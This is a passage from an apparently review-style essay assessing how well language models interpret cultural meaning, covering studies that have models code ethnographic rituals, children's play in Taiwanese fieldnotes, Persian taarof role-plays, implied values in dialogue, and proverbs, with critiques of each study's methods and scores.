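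Some of the categories are also technical. The earlier project tested a theory about "modes of religiosity", and the expert who coded for it presumably knew the theory well. The models had only each feature's name, a definition and the options. In *On Classification with Large Language Models in Cultural Analytics*, Bamman, Chang and colleagues surveyed ten classification tasks and found that prompted models were competitive with conventional trained classifiers on established tasks but did less well on newly devised ones. A category that exists mainly in one research programme is more like a newly devised task, whatever culture the text describes.

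The pattern of scores also fits badly with an explanation based on cosmology. The models did relatively well on a ritual's function, which is close to what the ritual is for, although knowing that a ritual is a funeral is far from knowing why the mourners cover the mirrors. The best score on synchronous marching was only 0.43, even though coding whether people marched in step requires no knowledge of their gods, only a mention of it by the ethnographer or a rule for what to do when there is none.

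### How well did the human coders agree?

For the synchrony features, two people coded each ritual independently and then settled their differences by discussion. Before the discussion, their average kappa was 0.57, ranging from 0.92 for singing to 0.25 for miscellaneous movement. Goodall and colleagues compare these kappas with the models' F1 scores and conclude that the best model matched people on dancing, where both scores were 0.79. But kappa and F1 have different scales, so the equal scores are weak evidence that the model coded dancing as well as people did.

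Their supplement contains a better comparison, the coders' "positive agreement". This is twice the number of rituals that both coders marked, divided by the total number of marks the two made. Applied to a model and a reference coder, the same formula gives F1, so positive agreement is the F1 that one human coder would get if scored against the other.

| Synchronous activity | Kappa between coders | F1 between coders | Best model's F1 |
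| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Singing | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.78 |
| Dancing | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.81 |
| Praying | 0.65 | 0.68 | 0.51 |
| Chanting | 0.46 | 0.56 | 0.60 |
| Marching | 0.37 | 0.40 | 0.43 |
| Other movement | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.46 |

The last column overstates the models' performance because it takes the best model and prompt for each row. The comparison is also imperfect because the models were scored against the labels the coders agreed on after discussion, while the coders' column compares their labels with each other's before it. Still, the coders averaged 0.64 and the best single model, GPT-OSS 120B, averaged 0.54. The coders were clearly better at identifying singing and praying, and scored close to the best models on the rest. The gap is much smaller than an F1 of 0.41 would suggest if a competent human were expected to score 1.

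A single expert coded most of the 115 features, so we can't compare the models' agreement with that expert to the agreement between two experts. (Three people rated two of the arousal features, and the researchers averaged their ratings.) On psychological discomfort, for example, a model's score of 0.30 would be respectable if a second expert had scored 0.35 against the first, but poor if the second expert had scored 0.80.

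The models tended to do better on features that the human coders agreed on. The correlation between the coders' kappa and the models' F1 was 0.61, and Goodall and colleagues conclude that human agreement sets an approximate ceiling on how well models can do.

That correlation is weak evidence, because it pools 42 scores (seven models on six features), and six features are too few to establish a trend. Even these six include exceptions; for example, people agreed more about praying than about chanting, but the models on average did worse on praying.

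The rarity of some features could also produce much of the correlation. Kappa and F1 both tend to fall when a feature is rare, even if coders are just as careful. Both coders marked singing in roughly 180 rituals, but they both marked marching in only 13, and only one of them marked it in another 39.

The idea of a ceiling also assumes that people disagree because the text is ambiguous. Sometimes that is the reason, and then no model could do better. But on five of the six features, one coder marked significantly more instances than the other. This looks more like a difference in how much evidence each coder required, which a clearer rule could reduce. Where people disagree because one of them missed a sentence, a model that reads every sentence could do better than either of them.

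The models agreed with each other much less than the people did, with an average kappa of 0.23 against 0.57. Goodall and colleagues infer that different models interpret ambiguous descriptions in systematically different ways. However, the average includes Llama 3.2, which answered "present" for nearly everything, and Perplexity Sonar, which never saw the descriptions. Among the other five models the average is about 0.42, which is still below the human average but reduces the gap by more than half. GPT-OSS 120B and GPT-5 Nano, both made by OpenAI, agreed with each other slightly more than the people did, with a kappa of 0.60.

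### Long excerpts and false alarms

Longer excerpts made the models slightly better at finding features that were present and much worse at rejecting features that were absent. For each standard deviation increase in length (on a logarithmic scale), the odds of finding a present feature rose by 8% and the odds of rejecting an absent one fell by 42%.

For example, a model that finds 70% of the features that are present and correctly rejects 80% of those that are absent would find about 72% and reject about 70% if the excerpt were one standard deviation longer. Roughly 84% of the expert's labels were absences, so a typical ritual might have 18 features present and 97 absent. With the longer excerpt, the model would correctly find less than one additional feature and raise about ten more false alarms.

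Goodall and colleagues suggest that longer texts give models more chances to make false matches. For example, a model might read that guests danced at a feast the week before a ritual and mark dancing as part of the ritual. This error would come from losing track of the text and would have little to do with missing cultural knowledge.

But some of the false alarms may have been correct. On the synchrony features, the human coders' false positive rate averaged only 4%, but their false negative rate averaged 51%. If the expert who worked alone on the 115 features missed things at a similar rate, a model that spotted them would have lost points. Details are also easier to miss in 5,000 words than in 200, so the expert's omissions could explain part of the effect of length. A second reader could have tested this by checking a sample of the false alarms.

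In the same analysis, neither the year of publication nor the readability of the prose had a detectable effect on F1, which is evidence against archaic vocabulary as an explanation for the low scores. Old books might still be hard for models in some way that these measures miss, but there is no sign of this in the data.

### What the models had to work with

The prompt told the models to return only a number, with no explanation. This probably lowered the scores. Dubourg, Thouzeau and Baumard (2024), in *A step-by-step method for cultural annotation by LLMs*, advise researchers to have the model justify its answer briefly before giving a score, because the justification supplies context for the score and lets people inspect the reasoning. (Some models reason privately before they answer, so a ban on explanations need not stop them from thinking.)

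Dubourg and colleagues also advise letting the model answer "NA" when it has too little information. Goodall and colleagues offered a "not reported" option only for the few features where the expert had used one. For the rest, the only options were present and absent. If an ethnographer describes a funeral without mentioning singing, the expert has little choice but to mark singing as absent, although the mourners may well have sung. If a model has learned from other books that these people always sing at funerals and marks singing as present, its answer counts as wrong, even though a knowledgeable reader would fill in the same background.

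A model therefore scores well by reporting what the excerpt contains, and it can lose marks for filling in what the excerpt leaves out. This makes the study a rather indirect test of implicit cultural knowledge. The expert's labels also record what the text conveys, which may differ from what happened at the ritual.

The treatment of Perplexity Sonar, the only model with web access, raises the same difficulty. Sonar received the name of the ritual, the culture, and the author, date and title of the ethnography, but not the excerpt, so its task was different from that of the other models. The researchers note that it did no better than the others "despite access to external knowledge". But the excerpts come from a database that requires an institutional licence, so a web search may not have found the original account, and anything true that it found elsewhere would count as an error if the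 excerpt did not mention it. Testing whether background helps would require giving a model the excerpt with and without the background.

Dubourg and colleagues draw a similar distinction between giving a model a text to code and giving it only a title, so that it must rely on what it already knows. They suggest using titles for well-known works but warn that this approach needs careful checking. They also point out that the two tasks overlap, because GPT-4 will probably recognise a film from its plot and use whatever else it knows about it. A model could likewise recognise a famous ritual from an excerpt, so a correct code does not show that it inferred the answer from the passage. When a code is wrong, the passage may still have contained the answer.

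### Ritual fasting in 56 societies

*Generating units of cultural analysis with large language models* (Syme, Motos and Placek, 2026) used the same archive and reached a much more favorable conclusion. Syme and colleagues had GPT-4 code descriptions of ritual fasting in 56 societies. They report that it matched or exceeded human performance on well-defined variables and exposed systematic omissions in the human coding.

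GPT-4 came out in 2023, before any of the seven models in the other study, so the difference in results can't be due to a better model. It probably comes from the task and how the researchers measured success.

The task was narrower, since the variables all concerned fasting. They came from evolutionary theories about why people fast despite its drawbacks, and included whether leadership was involved, whether people also abstained from sex, and whether they gave up resources. In a series of posts about the project a year before the paper, Syme (2025) mentioned 12 variables and 1,240 paragraphs. A paragraph about fasting leaves much less room for stray matches than a 5,000-word account of a ceremony.

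The researchers also handled disagreement differently from Goodall and colleagues. For 225 of the texts, they compared GPT-4's answers with a consensus reached by the two human coders. They also had GPT-4 give reasons for its codes. Some reasons showed that the model was wrong, and others led the researchers to notice that they had miscoded the passage themselves. They then used the disagreements to sharpen the definitions of the variables. In Goodall and colleagues' study, the definitions stayed fixed and the models could not give reasons for their codes, so a disagreement with the expert counted as a mistake.

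The posts report more mixed results than the paper's summary. Syme reported that, on the consensus texts, GPT-4 did as well as people or better on five variables, marked too many instances on three and did poorly on two. It was nearly as good as people at telling whether the person fasting was a man or a woman, but worse at recognising passages about both sexes, which were easy to confuse with passages where the sex was unstated.

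Two people had coded the other 1,015 texts without reconciling their codes. They agreed with each other only slightly more than GPT-4 agreed with each of them, but this is limited evidence of GPT-4's accuracy because the people's coding was not always reliable. On four variables their kappa was far too low, because they agreed about absences and often disagreed about presences. Another measure of agreement, Gwet's AC1, gives a lot of credit for agreement on absences and was high for every variable, so a researcher who reported only AC1 would have missed the problem.

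The researchers examined a sample of the disagreements and judged GPT-4 the most accurate on six variables. On three others, the majority answer among the two human coders and GPT-4 was best. On the last three, GPT-4 marked too much.

These results also call for caution, because people who read a fluent justification for an answer may come to accept it even when their first reading was better. Revising definitions in light of a model's answers also tends to produce definitions that suit the model, so the fairest test would apply the final definitions to new texts. Limiting the conclusion to "well-defined variables" could also make it circular, if people tend to judge a variable ill-defined after GPT-4 does badly on it.

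The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Both found that models do well on concrete features and mark some other features as present too often. In both, human coders missed things and often disagreed about rare features. Syme's team had a human benchmark throughout, and GPT-4 compared well with it. Goodall's team had a comparable benchmark only for the synchrony features, and the best models did reasonably well against it.

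### What a codebook leaves unstated

A codebook tells coders what each category means and when to apply it, but like an ethnography, it leaves things out. One of the synchrony features, for example, is dancing "in unison" by two or more people. An ethnographer who writes that the women danced until dawn has not said whether they danced in unison. Coders who work together might agree to count group dancing as synchronous unless the text suggests otherwise, and never write this rule down. A model without this rule will repeatedly code such passages differently from them, however much information it has about the women's culture.

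Dunivin (2024), in *Scalable Qualitative Coding with LLMs*, ran into this problem with much more familiar material: passages from the *New York Times* that mention W. E. B. Du Bois, the American scholar and activist. The passages averaged 94 words, and the codebook had nine categories, including one for passages that describe Du Bois as an activist. Dunivin observed that human coders learn the categories partly by developing them and talking to each other, whereas a model has only the written definitions. Rewriting the codebook for GPT-4 brought out information that its developers had understood but never stated.

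Small changes in a category's wording could change how GPT-4 applied it. One category covered passages in which an academic organisation engages with Du Bois's legacy. When it was titled "Academic Repute", people applied it correctly, but GPT-4 kept taking it to mean Du Bois's standing as an academic. Revising the definition didn't help, but changing the title to "Out of the Mouth of Academics" did, even with the original definition. GPT-4 also didn't count social criticism as "activism" even when told to, so Dunivin changed the word to "advocacy". Telling the model to consider "implicit" meanings often fixed a category it had read too narrowly, and telling it to stick to "explicit" ones often fixed a category it had read too broadly.

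Dunivin then tested the revised codebook on 111 passages that had not been used to revise it. GPT-4's agreement with the human codes reached a kappa of at least 0.60 on eight of the nine categories and averaged 0.68. GPT-3.5, with the same prompts, averaged 0.34. Asking GPT-4 for its reasons raised its average from 0.59 to 0.68.

GPT-4 scored 0.79 on "collective synecdoche", one of its best categories, which required a fair amount of interpretation. The category covered passages that mentioned Du Bois alongside other figures to represent a culture, an era or an ideology. GPT-4 failed on only one category, activist organisations engaging with his legacy, where it scored 0.30. That category had only 11 examples.

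Goodall and colleagues cite this study for a different conclusion, that ChatGPT was effective on general themes in "domains like gender and inclusion" but prone to struggle with interpretive nuance where the information was implicit. The citation is only partly right. The study was about Du Bois, not gender and inclusion. Dunivin did write that GPT-4 had trouble with edge cases, especially those that depended on implicit information, but described it as struggling "like a human reader", just after remarking that its interpretations were overwhelmingly accurate. The study therefore doesn't show that models are worse than people at interpreting what a text leaves implicit.

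Dunivin's methods might not have worked in the ritual study. Du Bois is one of the most written-about figures in American history, and GPT-4 will have learned a great deal about him in training. Short newspaper passages are also easier to handle than long ethnographic ones.

Some of the advice doesn't transfer neatly either. GPT-4 did better when Dunivin asked about one category at a time (0.68, against 0.60 for the whole codebook), whereas the models in the ritual study did better when asked about several related features together. The ritual definitions were short, so perhaps seeing the neighbouring features helped the models work out what each one covered. Goodall and colleagues name the lack of a codebook with detailed examples as a limitation of their study, and they cite work in which such codebooks improved results, including Dunivin's 2025 guide, *Scaling hermeneutics*. In Dunivin's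 2024 study, however, examples made results worse because GPT-4 carried over information from them into its reading of new passages. Writing good examples for the ritual study's 115 features would also have been a huge amount of work.

A better codebook can define what the researchers mean by "arousal" and explain how to code features that an excerpt doesn't mention, but it doesn't explain why a participant would be frightened of a particular mask. The models' low scores on inferred features could come from unclear coding instructions or from missing cultural knowledge. Testing the models with a better codebook on the same excerpts would help to separate these causes.

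### Where human review helps

Few researchers in this area suggest using the models without human review. Goodall and colleagues recommend checking the output against human codes and automating only the coding of features that are concrete, binary and explicit. Dunivin recommends that people review the passages that the model codes with low confidence.

One way to tell when a model is unsure is to ask it the same question ten times and see how often the answers match. In the ritual study, answers were right 81% of the time when nearly all the runs agreed and 68% of the time when at most half did. Even the higher figure is less helpful than it sounds, because always answering "absent" would be right about 84% of the time. The method worked best for GPT-OSS 120B and DeepSeek V3.1. Qwen 3 gave the same answer 99.5% of the time on average but was right in only 67% of cases, so a reviewer who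 relied on its consistency would have missed nearly all its errors.

Dunivin also argues that researchers can tolerate more errors from a model than from people, because a model can code far more texts and random errors tend to cancel out in a large sample. Dunivin notes that this works only if the errors aren't systematically biased, but in the ritual study they were. The models produced too many false positives, especially in long excerpts, and were less accurate for some regions than others. Suppose an anthropologist wants to know whether larger societies have more elaborate rituals, and the ethnographies of larger societies are longer. The false positives alone could produce a correlation, and coding more excerpts would make her more confident in it without removing the bias.

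Evidence from other kinds of text suggests that models can do routine coding well. Asirvatham, Mokski and Shleifer (2026), in *GPT as a Measurement Tool*, compared GPT with human annotations on more than 1,000 tasks and found it accurate across a range of subjects. Models seem to have more difficulty when researchers want an interpretation and not just a label. *Efficiency vs Depth in AI-Generated and Human-Synthesized Thematic Analyses* compares a model with human analysts on transcripts of Ugandan women talking about living with obstetric fistula, an injury from childbirth. The model produced similar codes in 2.5 hours, compared with 15 for the people, but its themes were poorer and it left out the quotations that would have conveyed the women's own stories. *The use and methodological reporting of large language models in qualitative research*, a review, cites a study in which ChatGPT-4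 had difficulty with themes that needed deeper cultural and emotional interpretation in Japanese.

Human reviewers can catch a model that has misread a sentence or applied the wrong rule. They are less likely to catch errors caused by missing background, because a reviewer who reads the same excerpt and knows no more about the people in it may make the same mistake. The right reviewer for a feature such as psychological discomfort would be someone who has done fieldwork in the region or a member of the community that holds the ritual.

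## Can models tell what people mean in everyday scenes and conversations?

Notes taken on the spot are a harder test than published ethnographies of whether a reader can supply what is missing. An ethnographer who publishes an account of a funeral usually explains at least some of it. Someone taking notes there explains much less, because she is writing for herself or for a colleague who knows the place.

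In *Reading children's moral dramas in anthropological fieldnotes*, Xu and Hernandez (2025) tried language models on notes about children's play. The notes come from a village of about 600 people near Taipei, where the American anthropologists Arthur and Margery Wolf worked from 1958 to 1960. Their research assistant Miss Chen, a local teenager whom the children trusted, watched them play and recorded what they said and did. The Wolfs never analysed the notes systematically. In 2018 Xu, an anthropologist, received permission to use them, and her team digitised nearly 1,700 observations, averaging about 250 words each.

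### "Kill that Strange Bird"

On 1 September 1959, two six-year-old boys with bamboo sticks set off to kill "that Strange Bird". They found a seven-year-old girl playing house, pointed the sticks at her and shouted "Bang! Bang!" She ignored them for a while, then said she would hide under the water. One boy threatened to shoot her through the water with an anti-aircraft gun. An older boy came along and suggested Nike missiles, which would turn the water into fire. The first boy then imagined her in a nest inside a volcano, where his missile would blow up the mountain. The children argued about where she would hide, then stopped to watch something else.

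The notes make it fairly easy to tell that this is a game. The guns are bamboo sticks, the girl answers in character, and "Let's say you are hiding in a volcano" is how a child proposes the next step in a story.

Xu also concludes that the bird is a military aircraft, which nobody in the episode says. The main clue is the weapons, since armies use anti-aircraft guns and Nike missiles against aeroplanes. Miss Chen added a note for Arthur Wolf that the bird came from a recent film. The rest of the evidence comes from outside the text. Mainland China and Taiwan had clashed in the Taiwan Strait in 1958, and that October the US Army sent a Nike missile unit to a site about 13 kilometres from the village. Decades later, a local informant told Xu that the film was probably about the Korean War.

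The aircraft is a less certain inference than the game. The children's details, such as nesting in a volcano, fit a monster film at least as well. In *Rodan*, a Japanese film from 1956, the army fires missiles at a volcano where giant flying reptiles nest, and the eruption kills them. Nobody has established which film the children had in mind, so a model that reads the notes and doesn't mention an aircraft has not clearly made a mistake.

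### How two models read the play fights

Xu and Hernandez began with S-BERT, a language model that turns a whole passage into a vector. They built vectors for six themes from lists of keywords, then checked which theme each observation was closest to. Conflict was the closest theme for 827 observations and play for 759. When Xu read the notes herself, she found that some of the "conflicts" were games. She picked out 24 of these pretend fights, including the hunt for the Strange Bird.

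S-BERT rated one duel between laughing boys as closer to conflict than a real fight in which a six-year-old made a four-year-old cry. The mistake is understandable, because "hit" was one of the keywords for conflict and observers use the same verb for real and playful blows. The anthropologist Gregory Bateson argued that play depends on a signal that "this is play", which changes what every other action means, and S-BERT apparently gave that signal too little weight.

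The researchers then gave the 24 episodes to GPT-3.5-turbo, an early ChatGPT model, and asked it to assess the mood of each episode, describe its topics, and score it from 0 to 10 for pretend play, conflict and cooperation. It did better than S-BERT. It gave the Strange Bird episode 8 for pretend play and identified the bird as a character played by one of the children. But it also gave the episode 8 for conflict and wrote that the children were "showing aggression and a lack of empathy". Across the 24 episodes, its scores were high for both play and conflict and relatively low for cooperation, even though children cannot stage a pretend fight without cooperating.

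High scores for both play and conflict can be consistent, since a game about killing a monster does have a conflict in its story. The model's comments are better evidence that it misread the scenes. In one duel, a bigger boy kept score by announcing "You die!" each time he touched his opponent, and GPT-3.5 took this as repeated threats of death. It also criticised the smaller boy for ignoring his grandmother when she called, as if this showed bad character, although he was in the middle of a game.

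Another group of children played at "carrying and killing a pig", and the model called the game "cruel and violent". Xu recognised that the children were imitating a festival in northern Taiwan where people slaughter pigs and display them as offerings to local temples. This cultural knowledge was left implicit because every child in the village knew about the pigs. Such festivals are described in print, but the researchers did not ask GPT-3.5 about them, so it may have lacked the knowledge or failed to connect it with the game.

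In a third game, the "teacher" let the pupil with the best grade hit the others on the hand. GPT-3.5 described the children as competitive and selfish. Xu attributes this to a Western standard, since Chinese societies have traditionally treated success in school as a virtue. Here the model seems to have correctly interpreted what the children were doing but judged it negatively, which is a different failing from misinterpreting the pig.

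These results are weak evidence about current models. The researchers ran GPT-3.5 in the summer of 2024, and it was long out of date when the paper appeared in December 2025. They found that it did better on this material than the newer GPT-4o-mini, however, so later models don't necessarily do better. Xu also judged the outputs herself and acknowledges that she was not a neutral observer. And because the researchers gave GPT-3.5 only pretend fights, we can't know whether it would have scored real ones differently.

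Nobody seems to have published a similar test of a later model on raw field notes. Goodall and colleagues used newer models, but on ethnographies written for readers. Most other evidence on everyday meaning comes from scenes that researchers or models invented.

### Offers that should be refused

At the end of a ride, an Iranian taxi driver says to his passenger, "Be my guest this time." A foreigner might thank him and get out, but an Iranian would recognise the offer as *taarof*, a form of ritual politeness, and insist on paying. Taarof also governs when to decline a host's food, how to deflect a compliment, and who goes through a door first.

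*We Politely Insist* (Gohari Sadr, Heidariasl and colleagues, 2025) tested five models on 450 short role-plays set in Iran. About 70% of the scenes called for taarof, and in the rest it would have been out of place. In one of the latter, an employee brings a traditional drink to a meeting and offers some to the boss, who would cause offence by declining. The researchers drew the expected responses from academic and cultural sources, and five native speakers reviewed them. GPT-4 then judged whether each reply met the expectation, and it agreed with human judges on 94% of a sample of 50.

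They also gave 30 of the scenes to 11 native Persian speakers, 11 heritage speakers (people with a family connection to the language) and 11 non-Iranians.

| | Scenes that call for taarof | Scenes that do not |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Native speakers | 81.8% | 90.9% |
| Heritage speakers | 60.0% | 87.3% |
| Non-Iranians | 42.3% | 81.8% |
| Five models (range) | 34–42% | 76–93% |

The models did about as well as people who had not grown up with taarof. Their good scores in the right-hand column are little evidence that they know the custom, because a direct reply is correct there and a model with no knowledge of taarof would give one. The answer key isn't perfect, since native speakers departed from it in almost a fifth of the scenes that called for taarof.

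The models were GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku, DeepSeek V3, Llama 3 8B and Dorna, a version of Llama trained further on Persian text. They are all well behind the models of late 2026. When the researchers translated the scenes into Persian, DeepSeek V3 rose from 36.6% to 68.6%, GPT-4o gained 33 points and Claude 3.5 Haiku gained 25. The translation added no information about the situation, and the English version already said that it took place in Iran, so the models apparently had much of the relevant knowledge already, despite their lower scores in English.

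Examples and training helped too. Showing Llama 3 a dozen examples raised its score on taarof scenes from 37% to 58%. Further training, on pairs of appropriate and inappropriate replies, raised it to 79%, close to the native speakers' score. Llama's score on scenes where taarof was out of place also rose, from 63% to 70%, which suggests it had not simply learned to refuse everything.

A model can give the correct reply for the wrong reason. When a woman offered to pay for dinner, GPT-4o insisted on paying, as taarof requires, but explained that the man customarily covers the meal. Some of the non-Iranian participants gave a similar explanation. Others did not recognise the ritual at all, and one replied "Excuse me? I said no!" when an imaginary host said, "I won't take no for an answer."

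Role-play also tests what a model does more directly than what it understands. A model might recognise the driver's offer as a ritual and still write a grateful reply, because it usually writes grateful replies. Asking the model what the driver expects would separate the two. Letting the conversation continue would also help separate them, since taarof often takes several rounds and these scenes allowed only one.

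*Unmasking the Factual-Conceptual Gap in Persian Language Models* (Sakhaeirad, Ma'manpoosh and Hemmat, 2026) tests knowledge of Persian customs more directly, using 315 questions and seven small open-weight models. The models averaged 76.7% on factual questions and 55.4% on questions about scenes, which the researchers interpret as a gap between knowing facts and reasoning with them. In their example scene, a mother forbids her feverish son to eat melon, and the right answer is that traditional Persian medicine classes melon as a "cold" food. But that question also depends mainly on knowing a fact, perhaps a more obscure one, so the models may have scored lower on scenes partly because the facts were harder.

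Their paired questions, in which one person follows a custom and another breaks it, are more revealing. Qwen2-7B accepted 84% of the correct behaviour but rejected only 19% of the violations. Some models approved both of standing up when elders arrive and of staying seated for comfort. Six of the seven models leaned towards acceptance, so a test of only correct behaviour would have made them look knowledgeable.

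### Values implied in dialogue

People also reveal their values without stating them. In *Can LLMs Grasp Implicit Cultural Values?*, Liu, Dey and colleagues (2025) built a test called CQ-Bench to see whether models could infer these values. They took statements from international opinion surveys, such as "Work is a duty towards society", and assigned each a random attitude, such as "agree". GPT-4o-mini then wrote stories of 500 to 900 words in which four or five characters chat in a setting such as a restaurant or a plane and indirectly convey five of these values. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini checked the stories for missing values, contradictions and lines that gave the answer away.

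In one task, the model had to identify the characters' attitude to a given statement. In another, it had to pick out which of 15 listed values were in the story. Three people did both tasks for 25 of the stories.

| | Identifying attitudes (F1) | Selecting values (F1) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Three people | 0.689 | 0.768 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.660 | 0.819 |
| o3-mini | 0.661 | 0.779 |
| o1 | 0.622 | 0.809 |
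| Llama 3.2 (3B) | 0.372 | 0.100 |

These scores are for models told to reason step by step. The larger models did slightly worse than people at identifying attitudes and slightly better at selecting values. With only three people and 25 stories, neither difference means much, especially as some people identified about 80% of the attitudes correctly and others closer to 50%.

Many of the models' errors were about degree. One question, for instance, offered both "probably should" and "definitely should" as options. When the researchers merged similar options, DeepSeek V3's score rose from 0.660 to 0.837. They concede that the model writing the stories sometimes failed to convey these distinctions, in which case no reader could recover them. A third task, in which models had to name the values without a list, was harder to compare because another model marked the answers and there was no human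 score.

CQ-Bench shows that models can infer opinions from hints, but it is a weak test of cultural background. In one story, a character implies that bribing voters is common by remarking that rumours about it are "just part of the landscape now". A reader who knows how people hint at things can understand this without knowing anything about the character's country. The characters' attitudes were random, so they don't fit together as the beliefs of a real community would. And because a language model wrote the dialogue, its hints may be easy for other language models to interpret. The models did worst on religious values, which may be significant because unstated background probably matters more there.

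### Reading too little into a sentence, or too much

Readers constantly add things that a text does not say, even when it involves no foreign customs. De Santis, Bonetti and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Comparing Human and Large Language Model Interpretation of Implicit Information*, using 30 English sentences, half about social situations and half about simple causes and effects. They had two models from 2024, Mistral Large 2 and GPT-4o mini, list what each sentence implied, such as people's intentions and feelings or what had happened beforehand. The models then reviewed their own lists and rejected anything that seemed unsupported. The researchers also asked people to judge the same statements as factual, deducible or wrong, and 280 participants remained after they excluded those who were inattentive.

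For the social sentences, the models were much stricter than the people. Mistral rejected about 22% of its candidate statements, while the majority of people rejected 7%. For the simpler sentences, the difference was small and not statistically significant, mainly because people were stricter about them. The models were also less likely than people to say which of two events came first. In the social scenes, they chose "no clear relation" in a third of cases, while people chose it in only 7%.

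This strictness may come as much from the instructions as from the models, because the prompt's examples of statements to keep and to discard helped set the threshold. People may also be more ready to accept a plausible inference they see written out than to make it themselves.

People also added many inferences that the models had missed. For the social sentences, GPT-4o mini produced a median of 6 statements and people proposed another 16. But this seems to compare one model's list with the combined suggestions of about 34 students, any one of whom would presumably have missed many inferences too. The students also disagreed about whether the models had been right to reject a statement, with an average of only 65% siding with the majority.

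In *DRInQ*, Arai and Ren (2026) found that models made the opposite mistake. The paper tested models on what a question implies in different circumstances. "Don't you feel cold?" might be an offer to turn on the heater, but when a timid guest says it to a host beside an open window, it is probably a request to close the window. Models had to choose among five interpretations, each plausible in some setting.

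The models tended to choose readings that were too strong. In one example, an older sibling "confidently" asks a younger one who is struggling with the groceries, "Do you need me to carry some of your shopping?" People took this as an offer of help, but one model chose "You clearly can't handle that by yourself." Arai and Ren report that models often focused on one negative detail and inferred hostility. This resembles GPT-3.5's interpretation of the boys' duel, although these models were much newer.

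On the 400 hardest questions, OpenAI's o3 scored 0.67, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.65 and GPT-5 scored 0.62, compared with 0.88 for people. These scores probably exaggerate the gap. The researchers chose these questions partly because models and people disagreed about them, which was bound to lower the models' scores. They also kept only questions on which at least four out of five people gave the same answer. If the human score comes from those same people, as it appears to, it could not have been below 0.80. GPT-4o scored 0.82 on the full set, but it had an advantage because it had written the scenarios.

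In both studies, models had trouble judging how much a reader can reasonably infer from a situation, which people learn largely from other people's reactions. Models rejected too many inferences when De Santis and colleagues asked them to discard weak ones, and they often chose a dramatic interpretation when Arai and Ren made them pick one. The studies therefore don't show that models are generally too literal or too imaginative.

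### What a transcript leaves out

Many ethnographers would say that tests like these leave out most of what matters. Kotiga, a cultural researcher formerly in the ethnography unit of the polling company Ipsos, made this argument in a 2026 guest post for a University of Surrey blog. She argues that ethnography is about what people mean, what they almost say, and "what they say with their hands". When someone she is interviewing falls silent, she counts to ten, because the person may be deciding whether to trust her. She thinks language models can never learn what would have followed such silences, because they are built to fill them.

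This is a reasonable argument, but it is mostly about how to do fieldwork. An interviewer who speaks too early changes what there is to record, and no later reader, human or model, can recover a pause that nobody wrote down. That doesn't show how well a model can interpret what was recorded.

Xu is a good example of such a reader. She never met the children, and most of what she knows about them comes from notes that other people wrote 60 years earlier, which preserve more of the setting than one might expect. When Miss Chen interviewed the children in the village, in Taiwanese, they said they would hit back if another child hit them. When Arthur Wolf gave them a questionnaire in their classroom, in Mandarin, they tended to answer that they would do nothing. These answers look inconsistent until the reader knows who was asking and where. The children told Miss Chen, their friend, what they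 wanted to do, and told Wolf, a foreigner, what adults wanted to hear. A model could draw the same conclusion if the researchers included those details, which a person would also need.

People and models can be tested on the same written record of a silence. In *Unveiling the Limits of Large Language Models in Inferring Pragmatic Meaning*, Eo and Lim (2026) wrote short English exchanges in which the reply contains no words. In one, a person asks for help with moving house, and the other replies only "...". Other replies were an emoji or a gesture described in brackets, such as pointing to a broken laptop. Readers chose the best of five interpretations.

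Six students scored 0.91 on these replies. The models averaged 0.67 on gestures, 0.51 on facial expressions and 0.45 on silence. The best model, Qwen 2.5 72B, scored 0.76 overall, while o3 scored 0.73 and GPT-4o scored 0.46. But most of the models did nearly as well as people when the reply was an indirect remark, such as "Oh, my legs hurt." Since the students and the models had the same text, missing information can't explain the gap.

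The models may still have had some idea what the silence meant. More than half of their errors came from choosing descriptions that were true but too vague to answer the question, such as "A is asking a question, and B is not responding to it." Giving the larger models a few worked examples improved their scores considerably, so some of the errors may have come from misjudging what kind of answer the researchers wanted. The exchanges relied on signals that the researchers expected people everywhere to understand. A silence that means "no" in one place and respectful agreement in another would be a better test of cultural knowledge.

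Some researchers have begun to give models the visual context that transcripts omit. *NARU* (2026) is a set of questions about long Japanese videos, in which faces and body language offer clues as well as speech. Some of the questions test *kuuki wo yomu*, or "reading the air", which means sensing a group's unspoken mood and expectations. *Read the Room, Read the Image* (2026) pairs indirect requests with pictures of the scene. Models often missed the requests in Korean but seldom missed them in English, and the failures involved knowledge such as Korean food culture and differences between generations. Even with the picture, the models needed to know what a Korean speaker would expect the listener to do.

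Transcripts of some conversations omit almost nothing. In *Toward Cultural Interpretability*, Jones, Satran and Satyanarayan (2024) analysed a 2023 online chat between the journalist Kevin Roose and Sydney, a Microsoft chatbot. Following a convention in linguistic anthropology, they attended only to the language and made no claims about what either party felt. When Sydney declined to reveal its code name, it apologised and gave a reason, as politeness requires. When Sydney asked Roose about himself, he often ignored the question, which was rude by the same standard. Because the two had communicated only in text, the analysis didn't require tone of voice, but it did require knowledge of American manners, which Sydney evidently also had to some degree.

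So the objection about transcripts applies to all readers, but not equally. Xu brought to the notes her own experience as a Han Chinese daughter and mother, which no archive can give a model. She had also read the whole collection, including the interviews with mothers, and could ask a local person about the film. Researchers could give a model both of these advantages, but GPT-3.5 got the episodes without them. The observations come to roughly 420,000 words, which some current models can read at once, so a fairer comparison would give a model the rest of the archive before asking it about the pig.

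## Can models interpret symbols, proverbs, stories and literary allusions?

A model could explain the children's pig game by remembering a published description of the festival, or by working out from the rest of the archive that the villagers offer pigs to their gods. Both routes lead to the right answer, but they require different abilities. The same is true of proverbs, poems and stories, where it helps to separate three abilities.

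The easiest task is recalling a published interpretation. A model asked what the green light in *The Great Gatsby* stands for can repeat the many study guides that connect it with Gatsby's longing for Daisy. A model can learn a conventional meaning from use, without a guide, because a proverb such as "Every cloud has a silver lining" means much the same thing wherever it appears. The hardest task is working out what a symbol does in an unfamiliar text. Suppose that in a new short story, a widow moves a blue cup to a higher shelf each time a visitor leaves. No critic has explained the cup, and blue cups have no conventional meaning, so the reader has only the story and general knowledge about widows and visitors.

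Successful recall is no evidence against the strong claim.

### Proverbs and idioms

Proverbs mostly test whether a model recognises a conventional meaning. They suit this test because people within a culture largely agree on what a proverb means, whereas a mask, if Sperber was right, has no message.

*BRoverbs* (2025), which tests models on Portuguese proverbs, describes an earlier test, ProverbEval, that covered Amharic, Tigrinya, Ge'ez, Afaan Oromo and English. Models had to choose a proverb's meaning from four options, fill in a blank in its wording, and produce the proverb that fitted a description. The fill-in-the-blank task doesn't test meaning, since a model could complete a familiar proverb without understanding it.

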